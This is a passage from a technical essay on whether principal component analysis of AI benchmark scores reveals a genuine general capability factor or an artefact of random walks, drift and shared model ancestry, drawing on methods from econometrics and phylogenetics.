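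Moore and Ahmed became interested in the problem through influenza. The H3N2 strain has circulated in people since 1968, and as it mutates, antibodies against older versions gradually stop working. Laboratories measure how well antibodies against one version block another, and researchers treat the results as distances on a map. Derek Smith, Alan Lapedes and colleagues found that a two-dimensional map reproduced the measurements well. It also predicted measurements they had left out, with a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and actual values, and extra dimensions did not improve the predictions. Moore and Ahmed note that Smith and his colleagues did not claim that the virus evolves in only a few dimensions, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the map.

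Moore and Ahmed repeated the procedure on artificial data from a random walk in 100 dimensions. They fitted maps to 90% of the distances and predicted the remaining 10%. Again, going beyond two dimensions did not improve the predictions. Maps can therefore predict missing values successfully even when the walk has no low-dimensional structure, as long as the missing values come from the same stretch of the walk.

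They then looked at how distance grows with time. In a walk with many dimensions, the squared distance between two points is almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them, because the random variation averages out. In a walk with few dimensions, the relationship is much more erratic. They compared the influenza data with 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions, and the data followed a straight line closely enough to make a walk of fewer than ten dimensions unlikely. They call thirty or more dimensions "quite likely".

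Subsampling can also reveal the true number of dimensions. Moore and Ahmed simulated a walk in 100 equally important dimensions, ran PCA on the first half, and applied the resulting weights to short stretches of 25 steps from the second half. The first component then had about as much variance as the others. A direction that separates early from late in the first half has no special importance in the second, because the steps there are independent of those in the first. When Moore and Ahmed made 14 of the dimensions ten times as variable as the rest, the method picked out those 14.

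### The same problem in economics

Economists often use PCA to summarise a hundred or more series, such as prices, employment and industrial output, and many of these behave like random walks. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that when such series have no common factor, a few components still account for nearly all the variation, and the usual checks don't reveal that these components are spurious.

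One such check is the scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in decreasing order. Analysts keep the components before the point where the plot levels off. With unrelated random walks, the first five components explain 61%, 15%, 7%, 4% and 2% of the variance, so the plot falls steeply and then flattens, just as it would with one or two real factors and some noise.

Information criteria, a more formal way to choose the number of factors, weigh the variance that each extra factor explains against a penalty for adding it. A widely used version by Bai and Ng keeps a further component if it lowers the logarithm of the unexplained share of variance by more than the penalty. For random walks, the share left over after k components is about 0.61/k, so component k lowers the logarithm by roughly 1/k. With 100 series of 100 observations, the penalty is 0.092, and the criterion favours about ten factors.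 With 1,000 series of 1,000 observations, the penalty drops to 0.014 and the number rises to about 70. More data make the answer worse because the penalty is designed for data in which only noise, spread thinly over many components, remains after the real factors. In a random walk, the next component is always larger than such noise would produce.

A third check tests whether the variation left after removing the factors still behaves like a random walk. Onatski and Wang found that the test often indicates that it does not. From this, a researcher could easily conclude that a few common factors cause the long-term movements in all the series, and that the rest is short-lived variation specific to each.

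They compare the problem to spurious regression, in which one random walk appears to predict an unrelated one. Most statistical tests assume that each observation adds new information. In a random walk, each observation mostly repeats the one before, so two walks can rise together for a long stretch by chance, and the tests treat every point in that stretch as independent evidence. PCA works from the correlations between all pairs of series, so the same problem arises across many pairs.

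Regression between random walks is safe if the walks are cointegrated, meaning they share a common trend and some combination of them is stationary. In a 2020 blog post on *Spurious Factor Analysis*, the economist Francis Diebold asks whether the same exception holds for PCA. He suggests that cointegration is at least part of the answer, since it implies a common factor.

*Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022, revised August 2026) simulates 50 random walks and 50 series of pure noise, each with 100 observations. The first three components seem to explain 22.6%, 9.9% and 5.6% of the variance, 38% in total, although all the series are unrelated. Bai and Ng's criterion gives at least two factors in all 1,000 simulated datasets. Since half the series are noise, 22.6% of the total variance is about 45% of the variance in the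 walks, close to the 44% that Onatski and Wang's formula gives for standardised data.

In the second simulation, half the series share a single trend. The first component explains 46% of the variance and the second only 2.8%, and the criterion correctly finds one factor every time. Hamilton and colleagues also show that the spurious factors disappear if PCA uses only the part of each observation that earlier observations do not predict. This is similar to Onatski and Wang's advice to repeat the analysis on the changes between consecutive observations.

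### If the walk is pulled back towards a mean

In a pure random walk, every step carries over in full to all later scores. Suppose instead that each new score is a long-run average, plus a fraction 1 − α of the previous score's deviation from that average, plus a random step. This is a random walk when α = 0, and each row is independent of the previous one when α = 1.

When α is small, the sequence at first behaves like an ordinary random walk, and the first component dominates as before. According to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, this lasts for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about ten when α = 0.05, until the pull towards the average balances the tendency to wander off. In much longer sequences, the first component has little more variance than the next few, and its share of the total variance shrinks. If the pull is weaker in some dimensions than in others, the dimensions with the weakest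 pull eventually dominate the components, even if there are relatively few of them.

PCA can apparently find a spurious factor even when many of the series are not random walks. In 2009, Harald Uhlig commented on a study that extracted factors from 245 quarterly economic series, only about half of which pass for random walks in a standard test. He generated artificial series that were equally persistent but unrelated to one another, and the factors in them appeared to explain almost as much as those in the real data.

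In *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, Onatski and Wang (2024) extended their theory to series that are pulled back towards their mean slowly and at different rates. In one example, some series are not pulled back at all, while those with the strongest pull lose almost two thirds of their correlation with their own past over a tenth of the observation period. The first component's share of the variance falls from 61% for pure random walks to 38%, still far more than for independent observations. In simulations with only 20 series, the share typically differed from the theoretical value by a little over a fifth of that value, and longer series did not reduce the error. Persistence matters more than the form of the series, as Onatski and Wang get very similar results for series that are always either 0 or 1 and rarely switch between them.

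Benchmark scores also contain noise that does not carry over from one model to the next, such as luck on a particular set of questions. This noise weakens the spurious factor but does not remove it. In a walk of 20 models, the accumulated steps have a variance about 3.3 times that of a single step. Adding noise with the variance of one step to every raw score reduces the walk's share of the total variance to 77%, and the first component's share from 61% to about 47%.

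### Adding drift

Random walks without drift can explain a large first component, but not a positive manifold. A benchmark's loading depends on how its scores happen to follow the first wave. Independent walks are as likely to follow it downwards as upwards, so about half the loadings would be negative. With ten benchmarks, the chance that all the loadings have the same sign is only 1 in 512.

Drift changes this, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein set it aside as "not an especially interesting extension" because it only adds one component, the drift itself, to those of an ordinary walk. They found what looks like a real example when they trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million adjustable numbers, and ran PCA on those numbers as they changed during training. The variances resembled those of a random walk with strong drift, with the first component larger than in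 a plain random walk and the others following the usual pattern.

For benchmarks, drift is the case that matters most, and a rough calculation shows that it has a large effect even in short sequences. Suppose that scores on every benchmark rise by μ per model on average, and that the individual steps vary around this average with a standard deviation of σ, independently for each benchmark. Over n models, the steady rise alone gives each benchmark a variance of about μ²n²/12. The random part adds about σ²n/6, the same quantity as in the walk without drift. The ratio of the two is

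μ²n / (2σ²).

The ratio grows with the number of models, because a trend builds up faster than random steps, which partly cancel. With 20 models and an average step as large as the standard deviation (μ = σ), the ratio is 10, so the trend accounts for 10/11 of the variance, or 91%. All the benchmarks follow the same straight line, so one component can capture the entire trend, and the first component explains at least about 91% of the variance. With many benchmarks the figure is closer to 96%, because about 60% of the random part's variance also lies along a straight line.

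The loadings are now also positive. From the first model to the twentieth, a benchmark gains 19μ on average, with a standard deviation of only about 4.4σ, so it is extremely unlikely that any benchmark will end lower than it started. Any two benchmarks correlate at roughly 0.9. By every measure in the previous section, this is a strong general factor. But the steps are independent, so an unusually large gain in mathematics does not make an unusually large gain in coding any more likely.

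Even when the average step is as large as the standard deviation of the steps, about one model in six scores lower than its predecessor on any given benchmark, assuming the steps follow a normal distribution. The table shows the share of the variance due to the trend for this case and for slower progress.

| Average step | Models that score below their predecessor | 20 models | 50 models | 150 models |
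|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ/4 | 40% | 38% | 61% | 82% |
| σ/2 | 31% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| σ | 16% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

These values are minimums for the first component's share of variance, and the actual share is well above them when drift is weak. For example, a walk with no drift has a trend share of zero, but its first component still explains 61% of the variance in raw scores. If benchmarks improve at different rates, the trend is still a single straight line in time, and the faster benchmarks get larger loadings when PCA is run on raw scores.

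With 150 models, even weak drift produces a first component as large as almost any in the published studies, and moderate drift produces a larger one, so this kind of walk can match even the highest published share of variance. Noise or a slow pull towards an average would lower the predicted share to any of the other published values. We therefore cannot tell whether a general factor exists from the size of the first component, or from the fact that all its loadings are positive.

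A trend common to all benchmarks is mathematically a common factor, but that factor is just a model's place in the sequence. It cannot explain why one of two models released on the same day beats the other on most benchmarks, which a general capability should explain.

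## Are AI models independent observations?

A correlation between benchmark scores gives every model equal weight, and the usual estimates of its accuracy assume that each model is an independent draw. But AI models build on their predecessors and train on overlapping internet text. Many are fine-tunes, which developers make by downloading one of the same few base models and training it a little further. Laboratories can also train a model on text generated by a rival's model, which is called distillation.

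These relationships affect a correlation matrix in different ways. Successive models in a single line produce the random walk described in the previous section, with or without drift. Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same scores, so the table repeats any difference between two base models many times. Distilling a stronger rival moves a model's scores towards the rival's on many benchmarks at once, so they can rise together even if the benchmarks need separate abilities.

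Training text that models share changes the correlations between benchmarks only if some models have learned from more of it than others. PCA subtracts each benchmark's mean, so raising every model's score on a benchmark by the same amount doesn't affect the result.

### Tracing ancestry from what models write

Few developers publish a model's full history, but researchers can recover some of it from the model's output. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations by how often they carry the same variant of a gene. The "genes" were short openings of mathematical texts or computer code, and the "variants" were the first few characters that a model wrote next. About 128 openings with 32 continuations each gave a good balance between accuracy and the amount of text the models had to generate.

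Using mathematical texts, the method correctly rebuilt the family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. With code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed their own clusters. The main exceptions were OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model, which ended up close together although different organisations built them. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

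Yax and colleagues also predicted benchmark scores from these distances, leaving out one model family at a time, and explained about 48% of the variance on average. That doesn't show that ancestry determines the scores. Two strong models may continue a proof the same way because they both get it right.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of dependence, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that 37 models all got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Common ancestry need not explain all of this agreement, because unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong option, as students do.

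*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they have the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes on unrelated questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much better the two sets of answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the characters used. On all ten benchmark families, pairs that wrote less alike were less likely to give the same wrong answer. The correlation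 averaged −0.22 with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, and about half that with better measures of meaning. They found little diversity across 20 providers, and suspect that training data, architectures and methods are converging, possibly with some distillation.

According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps in part because of overlapping training text. This result seems stronger but is less informative, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had been developed independently.

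All of this is evidence that the models, the rows of the score matrix, are related. The benchmarks, its columns, need not correlate as a result, because two models can miss the same questions without mathematics and coding scores rising together across models. How relatedness affects a PCA depends on the shape of the models' family tree.

### Two base models with three fine-tunes each

Real model families branch instead of forming a single line. Suppose two developers build base models A and B from the same starting point, and others make three fine-tunes of each. On every benchmark, building a base model adds a random step with a variance of 4 to the score, and each fine-tune adds its own random step with a variance of 1. The steps are independent across benchmarks, so there is no general capability in this example.

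If there are many benchmarks, the similarity between two fine-tunes is again the variance of the steps they share. It is 5 for a model with itself, 4 for two fine-tunes of the same base, and 0 for fine-tunes of different bases. Subtracting each benchmark's mean lowers every similarity by 2.17, to 2.83, 1.83 and −2.17.

The first component gives all three fine-tunes of A one value and all three fine-tunes of B the opposite value, so it only separates the two bases. Its eigenvalue is 2.83 + 2 × 1.83 + 3 × 2.17, or 13, and the total variance is 6 × 2.83, or 17, so it explains 76% of the variance. The other four components explain 6% each and separate fine-tunes of the same base. Even if fine-tuning changed the scores as much as building the base did, the first component would explain 50%.

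Adding more fine-tunes does not solve the problem. With hundreds of fine-tunes of each base model, the first component still explains 67% of the variance. Subtracting a time trend doesn't help either if fine-tunes of A and B come out in the same months, because the component is then unrelated to release date.

As in a walk without drift, about half the loadings would be negative, because A would beat B on only about half the benchmarks. A positive manifold requires one base to be better at nearly everything, perhaps because its developer trained it for longer on more data. Three hundred fine-tunes of that base would then look like three hundred separate cases of a model that is good at everything.

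McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, derived the same pattern for human genes. With two populations, the first component separates them, and the share of variance it explains equals the share that lies between them. Uneven sampling distorts these results. If 80 genomes come from one population and 20 from the other, the smaller group lies four times as far from the mean as the larger one. In the AI example, nine fine-tunes of A for every one of B would cut the first component's share of variance from 67% to 42%. Explained variance therefore depends partly on which base models are popular. McVean also shows that PCA cannot distinguish between two histories if each pair of samples has the same average time back to a common ancestor in both.

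### The base model as a common cause

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues studied this problem using real data from 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard often lists another fine-tune as a model's base, so they tried to identify each model's original base from names, architectures and sizes. They succeeded for 3,360 models.

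The six benchmarks cover general reasoning (BBH), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning about stories (MUSR), hard mathematics (MATH Level 5) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Across the whole leaderboard, the first three components explain 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance. Jin and colleagues repeated the PCA separately for the models derived from each of the eight most popular base models. For five of the eight, the first three components span almost the same space. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, have clearly different patterns, so a single PCA of the whole leaderboard mixes several structures.

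A dominant component remains within each base, explaining 63% to 91% of the variance, so differences between bases cannot fully explain the first component. But this is weaker support for a general factor than it seems, for two reasons. First, Jin and colleagues remark that GPQA and MUSR count for less in the PCA because their scores are low, which suggests that they did not standardise the scores. If so, a single benchmark with widely spread scores, such as IFEval, could dominate. Second, some fine-tunes are worse on average than their base, and clumsy training can damage many skills at once. When Jin and colleagues removed these models, the variance on BBH and MMLU-Pro fell significantly.

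Their causal model treats the base as a common cause of every capability. A stronger base raises all of its fine-tunes' scores, so capabilities can correlate across the leaderboard even if neither affects the other. Among fine-tunes of one base, the original training is the same for all and cannot cause differences. For base k, the model is

z = Aₖz + eₖ and x = Gz,

where x holds a fine-tune's six scores, z holds three unobserved capabilities, and eₖ holds an independent source of variation for each capability. Aₖ describes how strongly earlier capabilities influence later ones, which can differ between bases. G, which turns capabilities into scores, is the same for all of them.

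Their method, hierarchical component analysis, first takes the fine-tunes of each base separately and looks for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. These sums estimate the sources. Because the other capabilities don't influence the first, its weights must have the same proportions for every base. Once the method removes that direction, the weights for the second capability must also have the same proportions across bases, and then those for the third. The method tries every ordering and keeps the one that leaves the sources closest to independent.

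The best fit came from four base models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The first capability closely follows BBH and MMLU-Pro scores, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem-solving. It influences the second, instruction following, which influences mathematics. The published weights imply that general problem-solving accounts for only 14% to 38% of the variance in instruction following, depending on the base model.

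Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained four base models on the IFEval prompts. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 percentage points, as expected when models practise on the test itself, while BBH scores changed by no more than three points. Mathematics scores rose by five and three points in the two Qwen models, but did not improve in Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B. The experiment is stronger evidence that instruction following is a separate skill than that this skill generally improves mathematics.

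The general capability is also the least stable part of the structure. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first factor changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

Knowing a model's base also helps to estimate its missing scores. Jin and colleagues hid half the scores on three benchmarks for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated them. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, the errors were smaller when they used only the 332 fine-tunes of that base than when they used the whole leaderboard. Part of the advantage may come simply from knowing that family's average scores.

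### How biologists analyse related species

Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that human societies are not independent cases, because they inherit and borrow customs from one another. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists and biologists first responded by keeping only distantly related languages or species. This discards most of the data, and the remaining cases may still have unknown common ancestors. Biologists eventually kept all the species and changed their statistical methods, following a 1985 paper by Joseph Felsenstein.

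Revell (2009), in *Size-Correction and Principal Components for Interspecific Comparative Studies*, sets out how to do this for PCA, which normally assumes independent data points. The ordinary covariance matrix is replaced by

R = (X − a)ᵀ C⁻¹ (X − a) / (n − 1),

where X holds the measurements of n species and a holds the estimated measurements of their common ancestor. C records how much history each pair of species shares. Multiplying by its inverse stops the analysis from counting a change on a shared branch once for every descendant. If all the models lie on a single random walk, this is the same as running PCA on the steps between them. In the tree with two base models, it would reduce the first component's share from 76% to 20%, the same as each of the other four.

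Revell tested the method on 20,000 simulated family trees with 100 species each, and it recovered the true directions of variation much better than ordinary PCA. In *Comparative analysis of principal components can be misleading*, Uyeda, Caetano and Pennell (2015) simulated traits that evolved at a constant rate, but the first few components from ordinary PCA seemed to have changed quickly early on and then slowed down. This was because PCA had picked out the combinations of traits that happened to diverge most at the earliest splits in the tree.

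In real animals, the correction often makes little difference. For seven measurements of cats, Uyeda and colleagues found that the first component explained 96.9% of the variance before correction and 93.7% after it. For 23 measurements of *Anolis* lizards, the figures were 92.6% and 90.0%. In *Complementarity in Allen’s and Bergmann’s rules among birds*, corrected and uncorrected first-component scores for beak measurements correlate at 0.999. A real factor can survive the correction if the traits also change together along separate branches, and a general capability factor in AI models would have to survive it too.

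The correction needs a family tree, which is harder to construct for AI models. Developers keep much of the ancestry secret, and a model trained on a rival's output has more than one parent. Biologists and linguists have a similar difficulty with bacteria that exchange genes and languages that borrow words. Uyeda and colleagues also found that correcting with the wrong model of evolution distorts results much as ignoring ancestry does.

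### How many independent models are there?

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an estimate of the same accuracy. Suppose n models are divided equally among several bases, with m fine-tunes each, and the base accounts for a share ρ of the variance on every benchmark. If two benchmarks are really unrelated, the correlation that appears between them by chance is typically as large as in a sample of about

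n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent models. If the 3,360 models with known bases were spread evenly over 20 bases and ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 79. Chance correlations would typically be around 0.11, instead of 0.02 for 3,360 independent models. If the base determined the scores completely, the effective size would be 20.

The true number could be even lower, because some bases have far more fine-tunes than others and the bases are related to each other, as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are. The same concern applies to Ilić's leaderboard models.

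Even with 79 independent models, a correlation of 0.7 would be far too large to be due to chance. A small effective sample is a bigger problem for finer conclusions, such as whether there is a third factor or whether one benchmark has a higher loading than another. To estimate the uncertainty fairly, researchers could resample whole families of models instead of single models. Tieman and Markou do something similar. Each model appears in 37 of their 703 pairs, so they resample models rather than pairs.

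### Benchmarks are not a random sample either

Researchers tend to design benchmarks that current models can partly solve, and to drop them once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Open LLM Leaderboard replaced all six of its original benchmarks, for example swapping MMLU for the harder MMLU-Pro. This selection favours tests on which scores are spread out and still rising.

Selecting benchmarks whose scores rise over time can by itself produce positive correlations. Suppose scores on many possible benchmarks follow independent random walks without drift, and researchers keep only the benchmarks whose scores tend upwards over the period. This selection raises the average correlation between benchmarks from zero to a little over a third. Ten benchmarks selected this way will almost certainly all load in the same direction.

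Replacing benchmarks also leaves gaps in the score matrix, because few models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that these gaps are especially common for benchmarks released far apart, and that the available scores are subject to selection biases. The correlation between an old and a new benchmark may therefore depend on a few models that someone had a reason to run on both.

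The choice of benchmarks can change which capability appears to be fundamental. When Jin and colleagues applied their method to the leaderboard's original six benchmarks, with a different set of base models, the chain started with a capability that most closely matched TruthfulQA, rather than with general reasoning. TruthfulQA was only weakly related to Ilić's general factor.

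## Which patterns would tell a general factor from a random walk?

A general factor and a drifting random walk can both produce a large first component with only positive loadings. With a general factor, however, a model that makes a larger than usual gain over the previous model in mathematics will tend to do so in coding too, whereas in a drifting walk the two gains are unrelated.

### Three models of the score matrix

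We can split the change in a benchmark score, from one model to its successor, into three parts:

change = d + a·g + s.

Here d is the benchmark's average gain (drift), g is a step that has the same value for every benchmark, a is the benchmark's sensitivity to g, and s is the benchmark's own step, independent of all the others.

In the common-factor model, only g causes lasting differences from the average gain. Each score also has its own remainder, which doesn't carry over to the model's successor. In a walk without drift, d and a are both zero, so each change is specific to one benchmark. In a drifting walk, a is still zero, but d is positive for every benchmark.

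Real scores could easily combine all three. What matters is then how much of the variation in the changes comes from g.

### What the signs can rule out

Suppose several benchmarks follow independent walks without drift. If we turn one benchmark's path upside down, so that each gain becomes an equal loss, the new path is exactly as likely as the old one. PCA gives the same first component as before, except that this benchmark's loading has the opposite sign. With K benchmarks, all 2^K combinations of signs are therefore equally likely. In two of them every loading has the same sign, so the probability is

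2/2^K = 1/2^(K − 1).

This is 1/16 for five benchmarks and 1/2,048 for twelve.

Krakauer ran a PCA on 19 models and five benchmarks, and the loadings were all between 0.44 and 0.46. A walk without drift would produce five loadings of the same sign with probability 1/16, which is too high to rule it out on that evidence. In a wider comparison of eight benchmarks, all 28 correlations were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96. All-positive correlations guarantee loadings of the same sign, so their probability under such a walk is at most 1/128. Treating the correlations as 28 independent coin tosses would give one in 268 million, but they aren't independent. If mathematics tracks coding and coding tracks science, mathematics probably tracks science as well.

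K should also count only benchmarks that move separately. Twelve benchmarks in four groups of near-duplicates provide about as much evidence as four benchmarks, for which the probability is 1/8. If researchers keep only benchmarks on which scores are rising, as the previous section described, we should expect loadings of the same sign even without drift.

With those reservations, a walk without drift cannot explain an all-positive pattern across a large and varied set of benchmarks, but a long enough walk with drift can. Suppose the average step is a quarter of the steps' standard deviation. After 20 models, about one benchmark in seven would still be below its starting point, so mixed signs would be common. After 150 models, about one in a thousand would be.

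### The sizes of the later components

In a long walk without drift, component sizes fall as 1/k², so the second is a quarter of the first and the third is a ninth. The effective dimensionality, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, is then

(π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5.

In a principal component analysis, a random walk in a hundred independent dimensions would appear to have only two or three dimensions. If there is instead one general factor and the benchmarks are equally noisy, the sizes of the components should drop once, after the first, and then level off.

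Real tables are hard to classify this way. Krakauer's five components explain 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6% of the variance. The first share is far too large for an ordinary random walk without drift, and the other four shares do not level off. But a random walk with drift, a second real factor or unequal noise could each produce a decline like this.

*BenchScope* (2026) analyses results on the individual tasks of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The first two components explain 16.5% and 3.8% of the variance, a ratio of 4.3, which is close to the 4 expected from a random walk. But the ninth component explains 1.2%, about six times the share expected under the 1/k² rule. Noise in the single-task results may account for the excess, so the ratio of the first two components is weak evidence for a walk.

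*Detecting Spurious Factor Models* (He and Zhang, 2023), an economics paper, proposes a formal test. Its statistic is the average logarithm of the first k eigenvalues minus the logarithm of the next one. For a random walk, this is 1.39 at k = 1 and 1.50 at k = 2, and it rises slowly towards 2. With genuine factors, it jumps where the factors end and the noise begins. In simulations with 58 series, 53 dates and three genuine factors, the test rejected the random-walk explanation in 77% to 99% of cases when it used enough eigenvalues, depending on how far the factors stood out from the noise.

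He and Zhang also show that random walks without drift can produce a very large first component if they are smooth, meaning that a series that has been rising tends to keep rising. If the steps themselves follow a random walk, the first component explains 96% of the variance. In US employment data for 58 sectors, it explains about 90%, and their test does not reject a walk of intermediate smoothness. AI scores might behave similarly if a developer who starts working on a skill keeps working on it for several models. The sign argument would still apply, because rises and falls would be equally likely.

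This test is less useful for AI benchmarks, where the main alternative to a general factor is a random walk with drift. He and Zhang's spurious models contain no drift, so the test would tend to count a trend common to all benchmarks as a genuine factor. *Determining the dimension of factor structures in non-stationary large datasets* (Barigozzi and Trapani, 2018) proposes a procedure that separately counts common factors with linear trends, with random-walk trends and with no trend. Independent random walks with drift should have one factor with a linear trend and no others. The procedure is designed for large datasets, but most AI score matrices have only 5 to 20 benchmarks.

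### Shapes over time and loadings in different periods

The second component of a random walk without drift forms a U or an upside-down U when plotted against release date. If the walk has strong drift, the first component captures its straight-line trend, so the later components are those of a walk with that trend removed. These differ slightly from the components of a driftless walk, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe, but the largest of them, the second component, has the same U shape.

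A general factor can also produce a U. Suppose one ability drives scores on two benchmarks. Scores on the easier one rise early and level off near 100%, while scores on the harder one stay near zero until later. The gap between them is small for the weakest models, large for middling ones and small again for the strongest. Krakauer's second component contrasts school mathematics and short programming tasks with competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution and reasoning, but it is also roughly one between easier and harder tests.

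The absence of a U proves little, because Onatski and Wang show that spurious components can take almost any shape, depending on how each series relates to its own past values. Spurious components are also hard to recognise in small tables. In Onatski and Wang's simulations, the second component's agreement with its predicted shape, on a scale from 0 to 1, was typically 0.62 to 0.65 with 20 series and 0.82 to 0.84 with 50.

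Comparing loadings from different periods is more informative. In a random walk without drift, the steps in one period are independent of those in the next, so the two sets of loadings should be unrelated. A general factor should give similar loadings in both periods. A walk with drift also gives similar loadings, because drift makes the standardised loadings nearly equal within each period. Positive loadings in both periods are therefore no evidence against a drifting walk. To tell it from a general factor, we can check whether the small differences between loadings recur, for example whether science again loads slightly higher than coding.

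A test of whether components are reproducible should split the models by date, not at random. *BenchScope* finds that only the first two BigCodeBench components are reproducible across subsets of models. This is a good check against noise, but a random walk could pass it too. If we put alternate models from a walk into two groups, both groups contain nearly the same accumulated steps, so their loadings will be nearly the same.

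Splitting by date leaves few models in each period. Krakauer reports that the first component of a four-benchmark battery explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that a second factor appeared with reasoning models, but warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Random numbers for four models and four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60%, so the later figure is almost no evidence about the structure of the scores.

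### Why parallel analysis cannot settle the matter

Krakauer uses parallel analysis, which compares the real table with shuffled versions. Shuffling each column separately removes the correlations between benchmarks, as the test requires, but it also removes the similarity between neighbouring models that creates a spurious factor. A component larger than those in the shuffled tables could therefore come from related benchmarks, related models, or both.

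If scores on Zhu's 12 benchmarks were standardised random walks without drift, the first two eigenvalues would typically be 5.3 and 2.2 (44% and 18% of the variance). These are well above Zhu's random thresholds of 1.79 and 1.57, so parallel analysis would keep both components even though the benchmarks had nothing in common.

Even slight inheritance from model to model can be enough. Onatski and Wang work out when a random walk mixed with independent noise first produces an eigenvalue larger than any that noise alone would produce. If n is the number of models and K the number of benchmarks, their formula puts the threshold at a step size of

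(π/n) × (n/K)^¼,

measured in standard deviations of the noise. For 100 models and ten benchmarks, this is about 0.056. The accumulated steps would then make up only about 5% of the variance in the scores. The formula is exact only for very large tables, but it suggests that parallel analysis can detect a factor when 95% of the variation is independent noise and the rest is an ordinary random walk.

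### Simulating walks on the models' own family tree

A fair comparison needs artificial tables in which the benchmarks are unrelated but the models depend on one another as real ones do. Uhlig's artificial economic series, which were persistent but unrelated to one another, are a good template.

For AI models, the simulation would start from a family tree with release dates. Scores on each benchmark would follow a separate random walk, so a new model would start from its parent's score and take a random step that is independent of its steps on other benchmarks. The size of the steps and the drift would be estimated from the real scores on that benchmark. The simulation would then add measurement noise, keep scores between 0% and 100%, delete the scores that are missing from the real table, and fill those gaps with the method used on the real data. Running PCA on a thousand tables simulated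 this way would show what it finds when the steps on different benchmarks are independent.

Release dates alone would not be enough to tell a general factor from a random walk. On Krakauer's scale, where the weakest of the 19 models has a general score of 0 and the strongest has 100, GPT-4 scores 58. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat came out four months later and scores 0. This would be an enormous step backward if both models were on a single line, but on separate branches it is a difference between two developers, one of whom was much further ahead. The next section covers whether scale explains such gaps.

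Since the simulated walks have the same drift as the real scores, many of them will also have a first component that explains 80% or 90% of the variance. If the real component is about the same size, that is no evidence against a general factor. The useful comparison is between quantities that drift does not create, such as correlations between the changes from parent to child.

No published study appears to have compared AI benchmark scores with simulated random walks. Krakauer notes that models form a sequence but uses shuffled data for comparison. Zhu adjusts the scores for release date, which removes a trend but does not show what independent random walks would look like after the same adjustment. The published evidence for a significant factor therefore rests on comparisons with data that treat the models as unrelated to one another.

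### Comparing changes instead of scores

*Spurious Factor Analysis* recommends repeating every analysis on differences, which for AI models are the changes in score from one model to the next. In a random walk, these changes are the steps. A constant drift adds the same amount to every change on a benchmark, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. If the steps are independent between benchmarks, the correlations between benchmarks' changes should be close to zero, with or without drift, whereas a common factor should make them positive.

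Parallel analysis becomes a reasonable test again at this point, because independent steps no longer depend on their order.

The first component will usually shrink when we analyse changes between successive models instead of their scores, even if the general factor is real. Suppose general capability follows a random walk over 20 models, with steps that have a variance of 1, and each of ten benchmark scores adds independent noise with a variance of 1. General capability then has a variance of about 3.3 across the models. The scores therefore correlate at 3.3/4.3, or 0.77, and the first component explains 79% of their variance. In the changes, the common part has a variance of 1, but the noise has a variance of 2 because each change involves two noisy scores. The correlation falls to 0.33 and the first component's share to 40%. In random tables with 19 rows and ten columns, that share would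 be roughly 25%. A fall from 79% to 40% is therefore what we would expect if the general factor were real, and it wouldn't show that half the factor was spurious.

Differencing can also reveal a factor that was hard to see in the scores. Onatski and Wang show that spurious components can dominate even when the data contain real common factors, unless those factors are both strong and accumulate.

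The score changes must be between successive models of one family. Llama 2 came out after GPT-4, but subtracting GPT-4's scores from Llama 2's would measure the gap between two developers rather than a step from one model to the next within a family. If strong and weak developers alternate in release order, these gaps make the changes correlate across benchmarks, as the scores themselves do.

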